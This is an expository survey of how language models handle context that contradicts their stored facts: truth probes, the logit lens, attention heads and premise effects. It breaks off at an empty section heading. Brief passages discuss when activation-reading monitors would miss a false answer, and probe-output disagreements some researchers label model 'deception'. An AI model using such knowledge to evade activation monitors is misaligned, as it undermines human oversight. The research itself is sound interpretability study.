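# When context contradicts what a language model knows: what internal truth readouts show

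## Stored facts, claims in the context and truth readouts

A large language model is a neural network that learns facts as it is trained to predict the next word of a text. When a user types "Paris is the capital of", the model continues with "France". The country comes not from the prompt but from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. It is therefore a stored fact, which many researchers call parametric knowledge. If the prompt instead begins with "Paris is the capital of Italy" and then asks for the country, that opening sentence is a contextual claim. The claim and the stored fact call for different answers, which is called a context-memory conflict. Models often answer "Italy" in this situation.

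*Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's stored fact as whatever it answers when the prompt contains no contradicting sentence, whether or not that answer is right. If a model had learned that Paris is the capital of Italy, that would count as its stored fact. The contradicting sentence uses a word of the right type to which the model gives a very low probability, as in "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan". If the model then answers "Japan", the answer almost certainly came from the prompt.

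The answer alone doesn't show how the model arrived at it. A truth readout is any measurement that uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, to work out which statements the model treats as true. After the sentence about Italy, the readout can follow the claim, scoring "Paris is the capital of Italy" as true and the French version as false. It can also stay with the stored fact, still favouring France even though the model writes "Italy". Or it can differ between layers of the network, favouring France in the middle layers and Italy near the output. A monitor that reads activations could catch the false answer if the readout stays with the stored fact, but would miss it if the readout follows the claim.

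*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model's activations can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and the same information as non-factual at the end, even when the conversation is only a script that a different model wrote. The representation of generic information mostly stays the same.

### Tokens, layers and the logit lens

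Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small open model at the centre of *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. No layer replaces the vector outright. Each one reads it and adds something, so that after layer $l$ the vector at token $i$ is

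$$h_l^i = h_{l-1}^i + a_l^i + m_l^i$$

Here $a$ is the output of the attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and $m$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. This running sum is the residual stream. Because each layer adds to it, the same vector can contain some information that points to France and some that points to Italy.

Attention in these models is also causal, so a token receives information only from the tokens before it. Activations at the first token of a prompt therefore can't reflect a claim that comes later. Tighidet and colleagues use this to check their classifier, which predicts from activations whether the model will answer from the prompt or from its weights. At the first token, before the contradiction appears, the classifier does no better than chance, as expected.

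At the top of the stack the model multiplies the last vector by an output matrix $W_U$, which gives every item in its vocabulary a score, and turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens performs that step early, on the vector of a middle layer. In the notation of *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024):

$$s_l^i = W_U h_l^i, \qquad p_l^i = \mathrm{softmax}(s_l^i)$$

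On the final "of" in the Paris prompt, the lens would show which country leads at each depth. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in GPT-2, where the method began in 2020, the decoded distributions converge roughly monotonically on the final answer. It also finds that the lens is biased, because until almost the end of the network it gives some vocabulary items systematically more probability than the final layer does. The lens also shows only the next word. A model about to write "Italy" because a game calls for it could look the same through the lens as one in which every other internal measure has also shifted to Italy.

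### How researchers build a truth probe

A truth probe is a linear classifier that uses a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Researchers used probes to study other properties before they looked for truth. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the spread of probing to studies that looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length in a layer's activations. They warn that researchers must consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

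The recipe starts with statements whose truth the researcher already knows, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The researcher runs each one through the model and copies out the residual stream vector at a chosen layer and token. Poulis and colleagues use 1,594 such sentences about cities, 70% of them for training, and fit a logistic regression. With $h_i$ for the vector of statement $i$ and $\mu$ for the mean of the training vectors, the probability that the statement is true is

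$$p(y_i = 1) = \sigma\big(w^\top (h_i - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. The vector $w$ is the truth direction, and a statement's score depends on how far its activation lies along $w$.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point out a weakness in this. Suppose truth lies along one direction and some irrelevant feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression then tilts $w$ to keep the irrelevant feature from interfering, and $w$ no longer points along truth. Their alternative involves no optimisation at all. It takes the mean activation of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the mean of the false ones, $\mu^-$:

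$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x)$$

For test data from the same distribution as the training data, Marks and Tegmark insert the inverse covariance matrix, $\sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$, which lets the decision boundary tilt without changing the difference-of-means direction $\theta$. In the larger models, difference-of-means and logistic regression probes classify about equally well, but their directions can differ sharply in how much they change the model's output when added to its activations. Marks and Tegmark tested this on false statements about Spanish words, measuring how far the model's verdict moved towards "TRUE" on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model is as confident as it is for true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, directions from city sentences scored 0.13 with logistic regression and 0.77 with the difference of means. In the 70-billion-parameter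 version, the scores were nearly equal (0.55 and 0.58).

Both methods need labels, so someone has to know what is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, takes a question such as "Is Paris the capital of Italy?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). It subtracts the average "Yes" vector from the one and the average "No" vector from the other, because otherwise the most obvious difference between them would be the last word. Then it looks for a probe $p = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi + b)$ on these normalised vectors $\tilde\phi$ that makes the sum of two losses small, averaged over all questions:

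$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency loss pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. A probe that always gives 0.5 would satisfy it, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller one towards zero. The probe's answer to the question is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. Neither loss determines whether a high value means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe under both interpretations and kept the better result.

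A common measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 the probe tends to score false statements above true ones. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, meaning that the probe ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order, but this reversal was gone by the middle layers. AUROC also doesn't detect changes that raise or lower all scores equally. If a misleading context lowers every statement's score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same even if many true statements fall below the cut-off, so a study of contextual claims needs the raw scores too.

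### Where the probe reads

The formulas do not specify which token's vector to use, so Marks and Tegmark chose theirs by experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request to label it. Then they replaced the residual stream vectors, one at a time, with those from a run in which the city was Toronto, and checked how each replacement affected the label. The vectors that mattered were over the city's name, at the very end of the prompt, where the answer forms, and over the statement's last word and full stop, where Marks and Tegmark supposed that the model stores a summary of the whole sentence. The choice between the last word and the full stop matters, because when they read the last word, the main variation sometimes reflected the word itself, and sentences that ended in "China" clustered together whether or not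 they were true.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also disputes the practice of probing at the full stop. A probe on the full stop in "Boston is in the US." relies on the model to carry the truth signal to the end of the sentence. The paper shows that such probes also give confident truth predictions on words like "the" and "city", before the sentence has made a claim. Studies of question answering take the readout from the answer. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) uses the last token of the question and answer together, and Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, averages over the answer tokens.

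In the Paris case, these choices give different measurements. A researcher can add a test sentence, "Paris is the capital of France.", after the claim about Italy and apply the probe at its full stop, which scores a proposition the researcher chose. On the answer token "Italy", the probe scores the model's own reply. On the last token of the prompt, the "of" before any country, there is no complete statement to score yet, and the model uses the vector there to produce the next word.

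A probe read at the answer token can track the answer the model keeps, whether or not that answer is correct. Tran trained a probe to tell correct from incorrect first answers, froze it, and continued the conversation. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model kept a wrong answer after being asked to answer again (on 79 of 80 distinct questions). It also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model switched to it. Results on Llama-3-8B gave some support once Tran had trimmed the model's answers, but the pattern did not hold up on held-out questions for four other models. The finding is a reason for caution with answer tokens, but only weak evidence of a general law.

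### Three early results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the test tasks, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. They also ran something close to a test of misleading context, putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models' accuracy changed little, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. A CCS probe on the model's encoder, the half that reads the input, did not lose accuracy (82.1% before, 83.8% after), while a probe on the decoder, the half that writes the output, dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%. So in one model, part of the network still matched the stored answers while another part shifted with the output. It is less clear that the false answers caused this,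 because a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and Burns and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar format may have been the cause. The prefix also never contradicted the question under test, as the sentence about Italy does.

The theory behind CCS has held up less well than these results. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, a probe that classifies them by that feature can achieve the best possible CCS loss. When they randomly added "Alice thinks it is positive" or its opposite to film reviews, the trained probe predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

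Marks and Tegmark argued that a truth direction can generalize beyond one dataset. Their probes, trained on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. The probes were not simply detecting likely text. For negated city sentences, truth and probability have a correlation of −0.63, because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not separate truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed".

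Later work has narrowed the claim considerably. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that the truth directions for most pairs of tasks are nearly orthogonal, and that probes mostly fail to transfer between tasks. Poulis and colleagues got a similar result by changing only the prompt. For simple facts, the direction from bare statements was nearly orthogonal to the one from prompts that first ask "Is the following correct?" If one line of instruction can change the direction that much, a passage about Paris and Italy might too, which would make a change in the probe's score hard to interpret.

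*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compares querying, which takes the answer that the model finds more probable, with probing, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three sets of questions. Probing was more accurate in all six cases, by margins from less than one percentage point to more than twenty (GPT-J scored 50.4% by querying and 71.0% by probing on CREAK, a set of true and false assertions). Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was and found that most had explanations other than the model knowing better than it answered. Often the model's answer was confident and wrong while the probe was unsure, which they call confabulation. Often the two methods were good at different questions (heterogeneity), so a weighted average of both beat the probe in four of the six cases. Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently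 wrong were rare except on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors of its own. Labelled training data also explains part of the gap, since GPT2-XL's answers beat the probe on two of the three sets after fine-tuning on the same kind of data.

These are old, small models, and the study used a single prompt template for each experiment. Orgad and colleagues, whose work Tran summarises, later reported that a model may encode the correct answer while it generates a wrong one, with the signal concentrated in the exact answer tokens. Even so, probes and outputs disagree when no one has made a false claim, so in the Paris example, "Italy" in the output and France in the probe show little about the claim's effect until the researcher knows how often the two disagree without it.

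### The word "belief"

Researchers often describe such results in terms of what a model believes. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) allows that models may not have beliefs in the sense that people do, but uses the word because it is useful for describing how models behave. *Are language models rational?* (2024) briefly argues that models do have beliefs, because they know a lot about the world and knowing something involves believing it. It then considers the harder question of whether any internal state of a model represents the world and, if so, whether that state is supposed to be true, as a belief is. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the field pre-paradigmatic and proposes conditions that a representation must meet to count as belief-like.

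In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) set aside philosophical questions and treat a belief as a single hidden number for each case, such as the chance that a patient has kidney disease. They test whether that number predicts the model's responses to 16 different questions and decisions about the case. For the most capable models it does, with a concordance index (AUROC extended to outputs that are not yes-or-no) between 0.8 and 0.95. They also find that the number changes as a model reasons, so a model's belief halfway through a text may differ from its belief with an empty prompt.

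Used this way, "belief" is harmless shorthand for a disposition measured by a particular method in a particular context. "The model believes that Paris is the capital of Italy" can refer to a probe score at one layer and token, or to consistent answers to differently worded questions, and the two need not agree. A model's default belief is behavioural, meaning what the model consistently says as its ordinary assistant character when it has no reason to answer falsely. Liu and colleagues are similarly cautious about the confident disagreements they label "deception". They write that a model that believed one thing and chose to say another would have to show such a disagreement, but that the disagreement is not enough to establish that it did so.

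## How the contextual answer displaces the stored one on the way to the output

### How often models follow a contradicting context

When a prompt contains one false sentence followed by a question about it, recent chat models nearly always answer from the sentence. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar works. Each question followed a sentence that gave a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

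Most of the models follow the false sentence less often once they have answered the question themselves. In a two-turn version of the test, the model's own answer was already in the conversation when the user wrote that a new source disagreed. Claude then switched to the false answer 85.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 84.0% and DeepSeek V3 53.4%, although about a quarter of DeepSeek's replies gave neither answer. For GPT-5.5, the earlier answer had this effect only when it appeared in the model's own turn. When the user's message reported it instead ("You said ..."), GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time.

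How well a model knows a fact also affects whether it adopts the false answer. Jeripity Venkata used the Wikipedia page views of each question's subject as a stand-in for how often the fact occurred in training. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer, first for the least-viewed third of subjects and then for the most-viewed third. The last column covers only 100 questions, with a prompt that told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

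| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 / 98.7 | 95.3 / 71.7 | 11.8 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 94.6 / 71.0 | 11.8 / 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 / 97.3 | 96.0 / 94.5 | 11.8 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 / 94.0 | 64.4 / 43.4 | 76.5 / 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 / 72.0 | 84.6 / 53.8 | 55.9 / 27.3 |

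Only Llama clearly resisted the sentence on its own, and some of the randomly drawn answers made that easy (one gave an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul). Without context, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so for many obscure subjects there may have been no firm stored fact to displace. That can't explain the results for well-known subjects, where Claude and GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence 98.7% of the time.

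The instruction made the largest difference. When the prompt told the five models to answer only from the document, they all gave its answer essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, with the same document in view, GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 11.8%, compared with 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek. So at least three of the models could still retrieve the stored fact after reading the false sentence. In the first test, they probably gave the document's answer almost every time because they treated the question as being about the document.

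In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that an instruction of this kind gave much less protection. They first identified each of six models' stored answers by asking each question in several wordings and keeping only consistent replies. Then they prepared passages that agreed with the stored answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model's stored answer is that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party. When the task called for the model's own knowledge, GPT-5.2 chose its stored answer 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

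The passages may account for much of the difference from GPT-5.5's result. Sun and colleagues took their questions from datasets in which more than one answer is acceptable, so a plausible passage gave an answer that had real support, while Jeripity Venkata picked false answers at random from the right category. Stored facts also interfered when the task was to answer only from the passage. All six models did worse if the passage contradicted what they knew. Copying a sentence out of the passage was the only task that was largely unaffected.

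Researchers often cite fluency to explain why older studies disagree. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, and models still gave their stored answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages that argued for the false answer, and models gave that answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata, who compares the two, attributes the gap to coherence, because a passage with a swapped name still fits the original person or place. The 2026 experiment didn't vary coherence, but its bare sentences offered no supporting detail, so fluent argument is evidently not necessary to change the newer models' answers.

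*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that, in her group's tests, a manipulated context overrode unchanging facts more easily than facts that change over time or that people dispute. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry and found none, but nearly all the facts in that sample were stable. Augenstein also warns that artificial test sets exaggerate how often models reject a context, compared with documents that a search system retrieves.

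A passage in the context can displace a model's stored answer without contradicting it. Cheng and colleagues (2024, as summarised by Jeripity Venkata) found that placing a passage before the question made six models disregard their trained answer in over 60% of cases, even when the passage was irrelevant. To isolate the effect of a false claim, an experiment therefore needs a comparison passage that doesn't contradict what the model knows.

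### The attention heads that carry each answer

The first detailed accounts of this process inside the network came from small models. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?", using only countries whose capital the model knew. They switched off parts of the network, a few layers at a time, and measured the change in the final answer's probability. Feed-forward blocks mattered in the early layers, where they probably add known facts about France to the vector at the word "France". Attention mattered most in the middle and late layers, because it carries information to the last token, where the answer forms.

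Jin and colleagues then stopped the last token from attending to particular words. Up to the middle layers, the last token depended on the question, first on the relation ("capital") and then on the subject ("France"). In later layers, when GPT-2 XL was going to answer "Paris", blocking "Rome" in the false sentence made "Paris" more probable, but blocking "France" in the same sentence made it less probable. The false sentence therefore contributes to both answers, because the last token can copy "Rome" from it and its mention of France provides another way to reach "Paris".

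Jin and colleagues scored each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads by how much the stored answer or the contextual answer depended on it, and kept the top 5% for each answer. The first group, which they call memory heads, mostly brought the stored answer to the last token, while the second group, context heads, brought the answer from the prompt. In their account, the conflict arises where these heads' outputs meet in the residual stream.

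Jin and colleagues tested this account by setting to zero the heads that worked against the answer they wanted. Across eight models, removing heads that favoured the context raised the share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing heads that favoured memory raised the share of contextual answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because removing the heads changed the answers. The effect was weaker outside the capital-city data used to choose the heads. In GPT-2 XL, the share of stored answers rose from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% on a dataset about countries. Jin and colleagues did not measure how removing the heads affected the models' other abilities.

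When the prompt told GPT-2 XL to rely on its memory, its share of stored answers for capitals fell from 59.2% to 12.5%. That instruction brings back the stored fact in GPT-5.5, but GPT-2 XL, the model whose heads Jin and colleagues describe in most detail, could not follow it.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, traced the two answers through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and repeated the work on Pythia-6.9B. A typical prompt read "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the false answer a higher probability than the stored one in 96% of 10,000 such prompts, although it had completed every sentence correctly without the false statement. The word "Redefine" presumably made the false answer more likely.

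Through the logit lens, "Apple" first appears at the word "iPhone" and "Google" at the word "Google". Attention then moves both to the last token, where their scores rise layer by layer from below 1 to around 15. After the fifth layer, "Google" scores higher, mainly because of the attention blocks. The score of the stored answer, "Apple", keeps rising all the way to the output, but the score of the copied answer, "Google", rises more.

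Ortu and colleagues disagree with Jin and colleagues about how some heads favor the stored answer. Ortu and colleagues found that all the highly active heads attend to the false answer in the prompt, whichever answer they favor. The heads that favor the stored answer, "Apple", do so mainly by lowering the score of the false one, "Google". Jin and colleagues decoded the output of individual heads and found the stored answer there. The two studies used different models and prompts, so each may be right about its own case. The difference matters because a head that lowers the score of a copied word need not contain the stored fact.

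Both descriptions may not hold for newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found that attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B specialised far less in one answer or the other.

### Answers that lead in the middle layers and lose later

In GPT-2 small, the stored and contextual answers both strengthen together on the way to the output. Other logit lens experiments found that the right answer can lead partway through the network and then lose that lead in later layers.

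Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models classification tasks preceded by worked examples with wrong labels. The labels were consistently wrong within a prompt, so every vegetable might be labelled "sport". When they decoded an answer at each layer, accuracy in the early layers was about the same whether the examples were correct or wrong. The two accuracies then diverged sharply, between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two of the datasets. After that point, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones.

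Averaged over 14 tasks, GPT-J was right 65.5% of the time with correct examples and 37.4% with wrong ones. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised accuracy with wrong examples to 47.7%. Switching off only the attention heads in those layers worked almost as well (47.6%), while switching off only the feed-forward blocks made little difference (38.0%). Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing five of these, about 1% of all heads, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by 38.9% on average.

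So late copying causes part of the damage. But GPT-J remained far below 65.5% even with the late layers off, so the middle layers did not contain an intact correct answer. Turning off the late layers in GPT-NeoX added less than one percentage point. A wrong label also differs from a false claim about the world. A model that labels a beet "sport" after many such examples has learned the prompt's rule, which it can do without treating "A beet is a sport" as true.

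Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, counted late reversals in 500 cases of knowledge conflict from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia articles. They tracked the rank of the gold answer, the one the dataset marks as correct, at each layer. In 282 cases it ranked first at some point but was not the final prediction. In 154 of these it ranked first in the middle layers and lost first place later, and in the other 128 it lost first place only at the last layer.

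Here the gold answer loses, and it isn't necessarily the stored one. Ma and colleagues study models that ignore a correct document, so in their account the gold answer comes from the context and stored knowledge overrides it, which is the reverse of the Paris example. The 282 cases show that an answer can lead in the middle of a network and still lose, but they can't be counted as cases where a false claim displaced a stored fact.

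It is also uncertain how often stored knowledge was responsible. The main example is a question about the number of episodes in season 5 of a television series. The middle layers favour the gold answer, 111, but the model then outputs 5, which appears in the question. Copying from the prompt could explain that mistake equally well. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some rank changes may be legitimate reasoning steps. Their count also does not show how often a wrong answer ranks first for a few layers before the model answers correctly.

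Their evidence for the role of stored knowledge comes mostly from a repair. They first pick a target word, roughly the one whose score the context raises most and to which the model attends. If $w$ is the row of the output matrix for that word and $u_l$ is what the feed-forward block at layer $l$ adds to the residual stream, then the block lowers the word's score when $u_l^\top w < 0$. In those layers they add

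$$\phi_l = -\frac{u_l^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

which cancels exactly that part of the block's output. On NQ-Swap, a test with swapped names in the passages, this raised the accuracy of LLaMA3-8B-instruct from 60.7% to 79.3%, where the correct answer is the one in the passage.

The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence about memory. The algebra in *CoRect* shows that cancelling a contribution that lowers a word's score will raise that score, whatever the contribution represents. An older method reached 80.1% on the same test without changing the inner layers, only by comparing the model's final scores with and without the passage.

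### Predicting which source the model will use

The logit lens tracks two particular words. Tighidet and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict from the activations whether the answer will come from the context or from the model's stored knowledge. The classifier resembles a truth probe in form, but its task doesn't require separating true from false.

The researchers tested the classifier on Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. The models copied the false sentence far more often than they answered from stored knowledge, so the researchers discarded copied cases until the two classes were equal, which left about 2,000 prompts per model. To keep the classifier from memorising particular kinds of fact, they grouped the relations by topic, such as geography or religion, trained it on all but one group, and tested it on the remaining group. Its best accuracy was 87%, against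 50% for guessing, using activations from layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B at the last token of the relation in the query (the final "of" in "Paris is the capital of"). Activations inside the feed-forward blocks predicted the source of the answer better than attention outputs did. Some signal was already present at the contradicting word, before the model had processed the query.

These accuracies vary with the random choice of which copied cases to discard, with a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points in some settings. It is also unclear what the classifier detects. Subjects on which a model kept its stored answer occurred more often in The Pile, a large collection of training text, than subjects on which it copied. The classifier could therefore predict the source fairly well from activations that reflect how familiar a name is, without any representation of the conflict. The control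 at the first token of the prompt only partly rules this out, because many names take several tokens and the first one may not identify the subject.

To move from prediction to cause, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, switched off a small set of neurons in the last layer. The output matrix responds strongly to some directions in the residual stream and barely to others. If the columns of $V_0$ are the directions it nearly ignores, and $w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$ is the vector that neuron $i$ writes, then

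$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert V_0^\top w_{\text{out}}^{(i)} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{out}}^{(i)} \rVert}$$

is close to 1 when the neuron writes almost entirely into the ignored directions. Neurons with a high $\rho$ and little direct effect on the differences between vocabulary scores are called entropy neurons. They change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, but mostly leave the order of those words alone. Earlier work had suggested that they also restrain copying.

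Phi-1.5 has 12 such neurons among the 8,192 in its last feed-forward block. Fixing them at their average value changed the source of the answer in 1.0% of prompts. In the other four models, it was between 0.1% and 0.5%. These effects are small, but in three of the five models they were larger than the effects of at least 98% of random neuron sets of the same size.

The direction of the changes only weakly supports the idea that entropy neurons protect stored facts. In four models, the clearest movement towards the context came from answers that had matched neither source. In Llama-3-8B, for example, 6.2% of those answers switched to the context, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Stored answers switched to contextual ones more often than in the random control only in Phi-1.5 (0.4% against 0.2%) and Mistral-7B (2.2% against 0.6%). Forcing the neurons to unusually high values in Llama-3-8B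 had a far larger effect, changing the answer's source in 99.5% of prompts, but that figure doesn't separate answers that moved to the context from answers that came to match neither source. At ordinary values, entropy neurons may restrain copying slightly, but they rarely determine whether the model answers "France" or "Italy".

### Why a losing answer is not a verdict on the claim

Suppose a prompt claims that Paris is the capital of Italy and then asks the model to complete the same sentence. The logit lens shows "France" ahead in a middle layer and "Italy" ahead at the output. The model may have represented the claim as false and followed the prompt anyway. Alternatively, the name "Paris" may evoke "France" through ordinary association, whatever the prompt asserts, and the heads that copy "Italy" may then outweigh it. In that case, the network may never have compared the claim with the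 stored fact.

The logit lens cannot distinguish these explanations because it shows only the likely next word, and "France" is likely after "Paris" even where it would make the sentence false. Even if "Italy" were the top prediction at every layer, the model could still represent "Paris is the capital of Italy" as false, because it can copy a word from the prompt without representing the sentence that contains it as true.

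If Claude returns to its stored answer when told to use its own knowledge, the fact was still available. But the instruction also changes the activations that a researcher would want to read. To get evidence about the false claim itself, researchers have to score complete test statements with a truth probe, once after the claim and once after a passage that doesn't contradict what the model knows.

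## How one contradicting premise or passage changes the truth readout

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how a truth probe's score for one sentence, the hypothesis, changes when it follows another sentence, the premise, that bears on whether the hypothesis is true. One of their examples starts with a school science question about whether a tree's trunk mainly provides air or support. Next comes the premise, "A trunk is a part of a tree for supporting the tree", marked as either correct or incorrect. The prompt ends with the hypothesis that "support" is the right answer. Marking the premise as incorrect contradicts something the model very likely knows.

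### Four probes, with and without premises

Schouten and colleagues tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and the open model OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The science questions come from the dataset EntailmentBank. A second dataset, SNLI, has descriptions of pictures that the model can't see, so stored facts can't settle whether a hypothesis is true. For example, a premise might be "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet".

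The probes were logistic regression, difference of means, CCS and a new method, contrast-consistent reflection (CCR). Schouten and colleagues added CCR because CCS didn't settle reliably on a good direction with their data. CCR needs no labels either. It takes the vector $x^+$ of a sentence that the prompt calls correct and the vector $x^-$ of the same sentence called incorrect. It then looks for a direction $u$ of length 1 that makes the two vectors mirror images of each other:

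$$\min_u \; \lVert x^+ - (I - 2uu^\top)\,x^- \rVert^2$$

Every probe reads the model's activations at the full stop that ends the hypothesis. Schouten and colleagues trained each kind of probe twice, once on hypotheses alone and once on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. If a model represented the truth value it assigns without context along a separate direction, a probe trained on hypotheses alone could find that direction, and its scores would then stay the same whatever the premise.

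### The premise effect, worked through for Paris

The premise effect is the change in the hypothesis's probability when an affirmed premise comes before it:

$$PE = p(h; q^+) - p(h)$$

Here $p(h)$ is the probability the probe gives the hypothesis alone, and $p(h; q^+)$ is the probability it gives the hypothesis after a premise that the prompt labels correct. For example, the hypothesis could be "Paris is the capital of France" and the premise "Paris is the capital of Italy". With invented probabilities of 0.90 for the hypothesis alone and 0.60 after the premise, the premise effect is 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30.

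That drop could come from the claim or just from having more text in the prompt. Schouten and colleagues therefore also put meaningless or irrelevant premises before the hypothesis and divided the resulting change by the premise effect. They call the score E1 when the premise is random letters and E2 when it is a real sentence unrelated to the hypothesis. If a sentence about the weather lowered the Paris score from 0.90 to 0.75, E2 would be 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5, and extra text could account for half the apparent effect of the claim.

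The other two scores use $p(h; q^-)$, the probability after the prompt has called the premise incorrect:

$$E_3 = \max\left\{\frac{p(h;q^-) - p(h)}{PE},\ 0\right\}, \qquad E_4 = \left|\frac{p(h;q^-) - p(h;q^+)}{PE}\right|$$

Schouten and colleagues separate two ways a model might handle a premise. With a conditional belief, the model accepts whatever is asserted in the prompt. Affirming and denying the premise should then shift the readout for the hypothesis in opposite directions, and E3 is above zero when both shift it in the same direction. With a marginal belief, the model judges the premise by its own knowledge. Labeling the premise correct or incorrect in the prompt should then not affect the readout, and E4 is above zero when it does. For any single pair, E3 and E4 add up to at least 1, so no readout can do well on both.

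If denying the claim about Italy raises the invented Paris score to 0.95, E3 is 0 and E4 is 0.35 / 0.30, or about 1.17, as it would be for a model that treats the prompt as true. If the denial instead lowers the score to 0.62, nearly as far as the assertion did, E3 is 0.93 and E4 is 0.07, because the score falls whenever the prompt mentions Paris and Italy together, regardless of the claim made about them.

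Dividing by the premise effect can mislead when the readout barely changes, which is the case that matters most for stored facts. Suppose the readout still favors France and the claim lowers the score only from 0.90 to 0.89. An unrelated sentence that lowers it to 0.88 then gives an E2 of 2, even though both changes are small. Ratios such as E2 are better suited to readouts that move, and the raw premise effect is more informative for those that don't.

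### What the premises did to the scores

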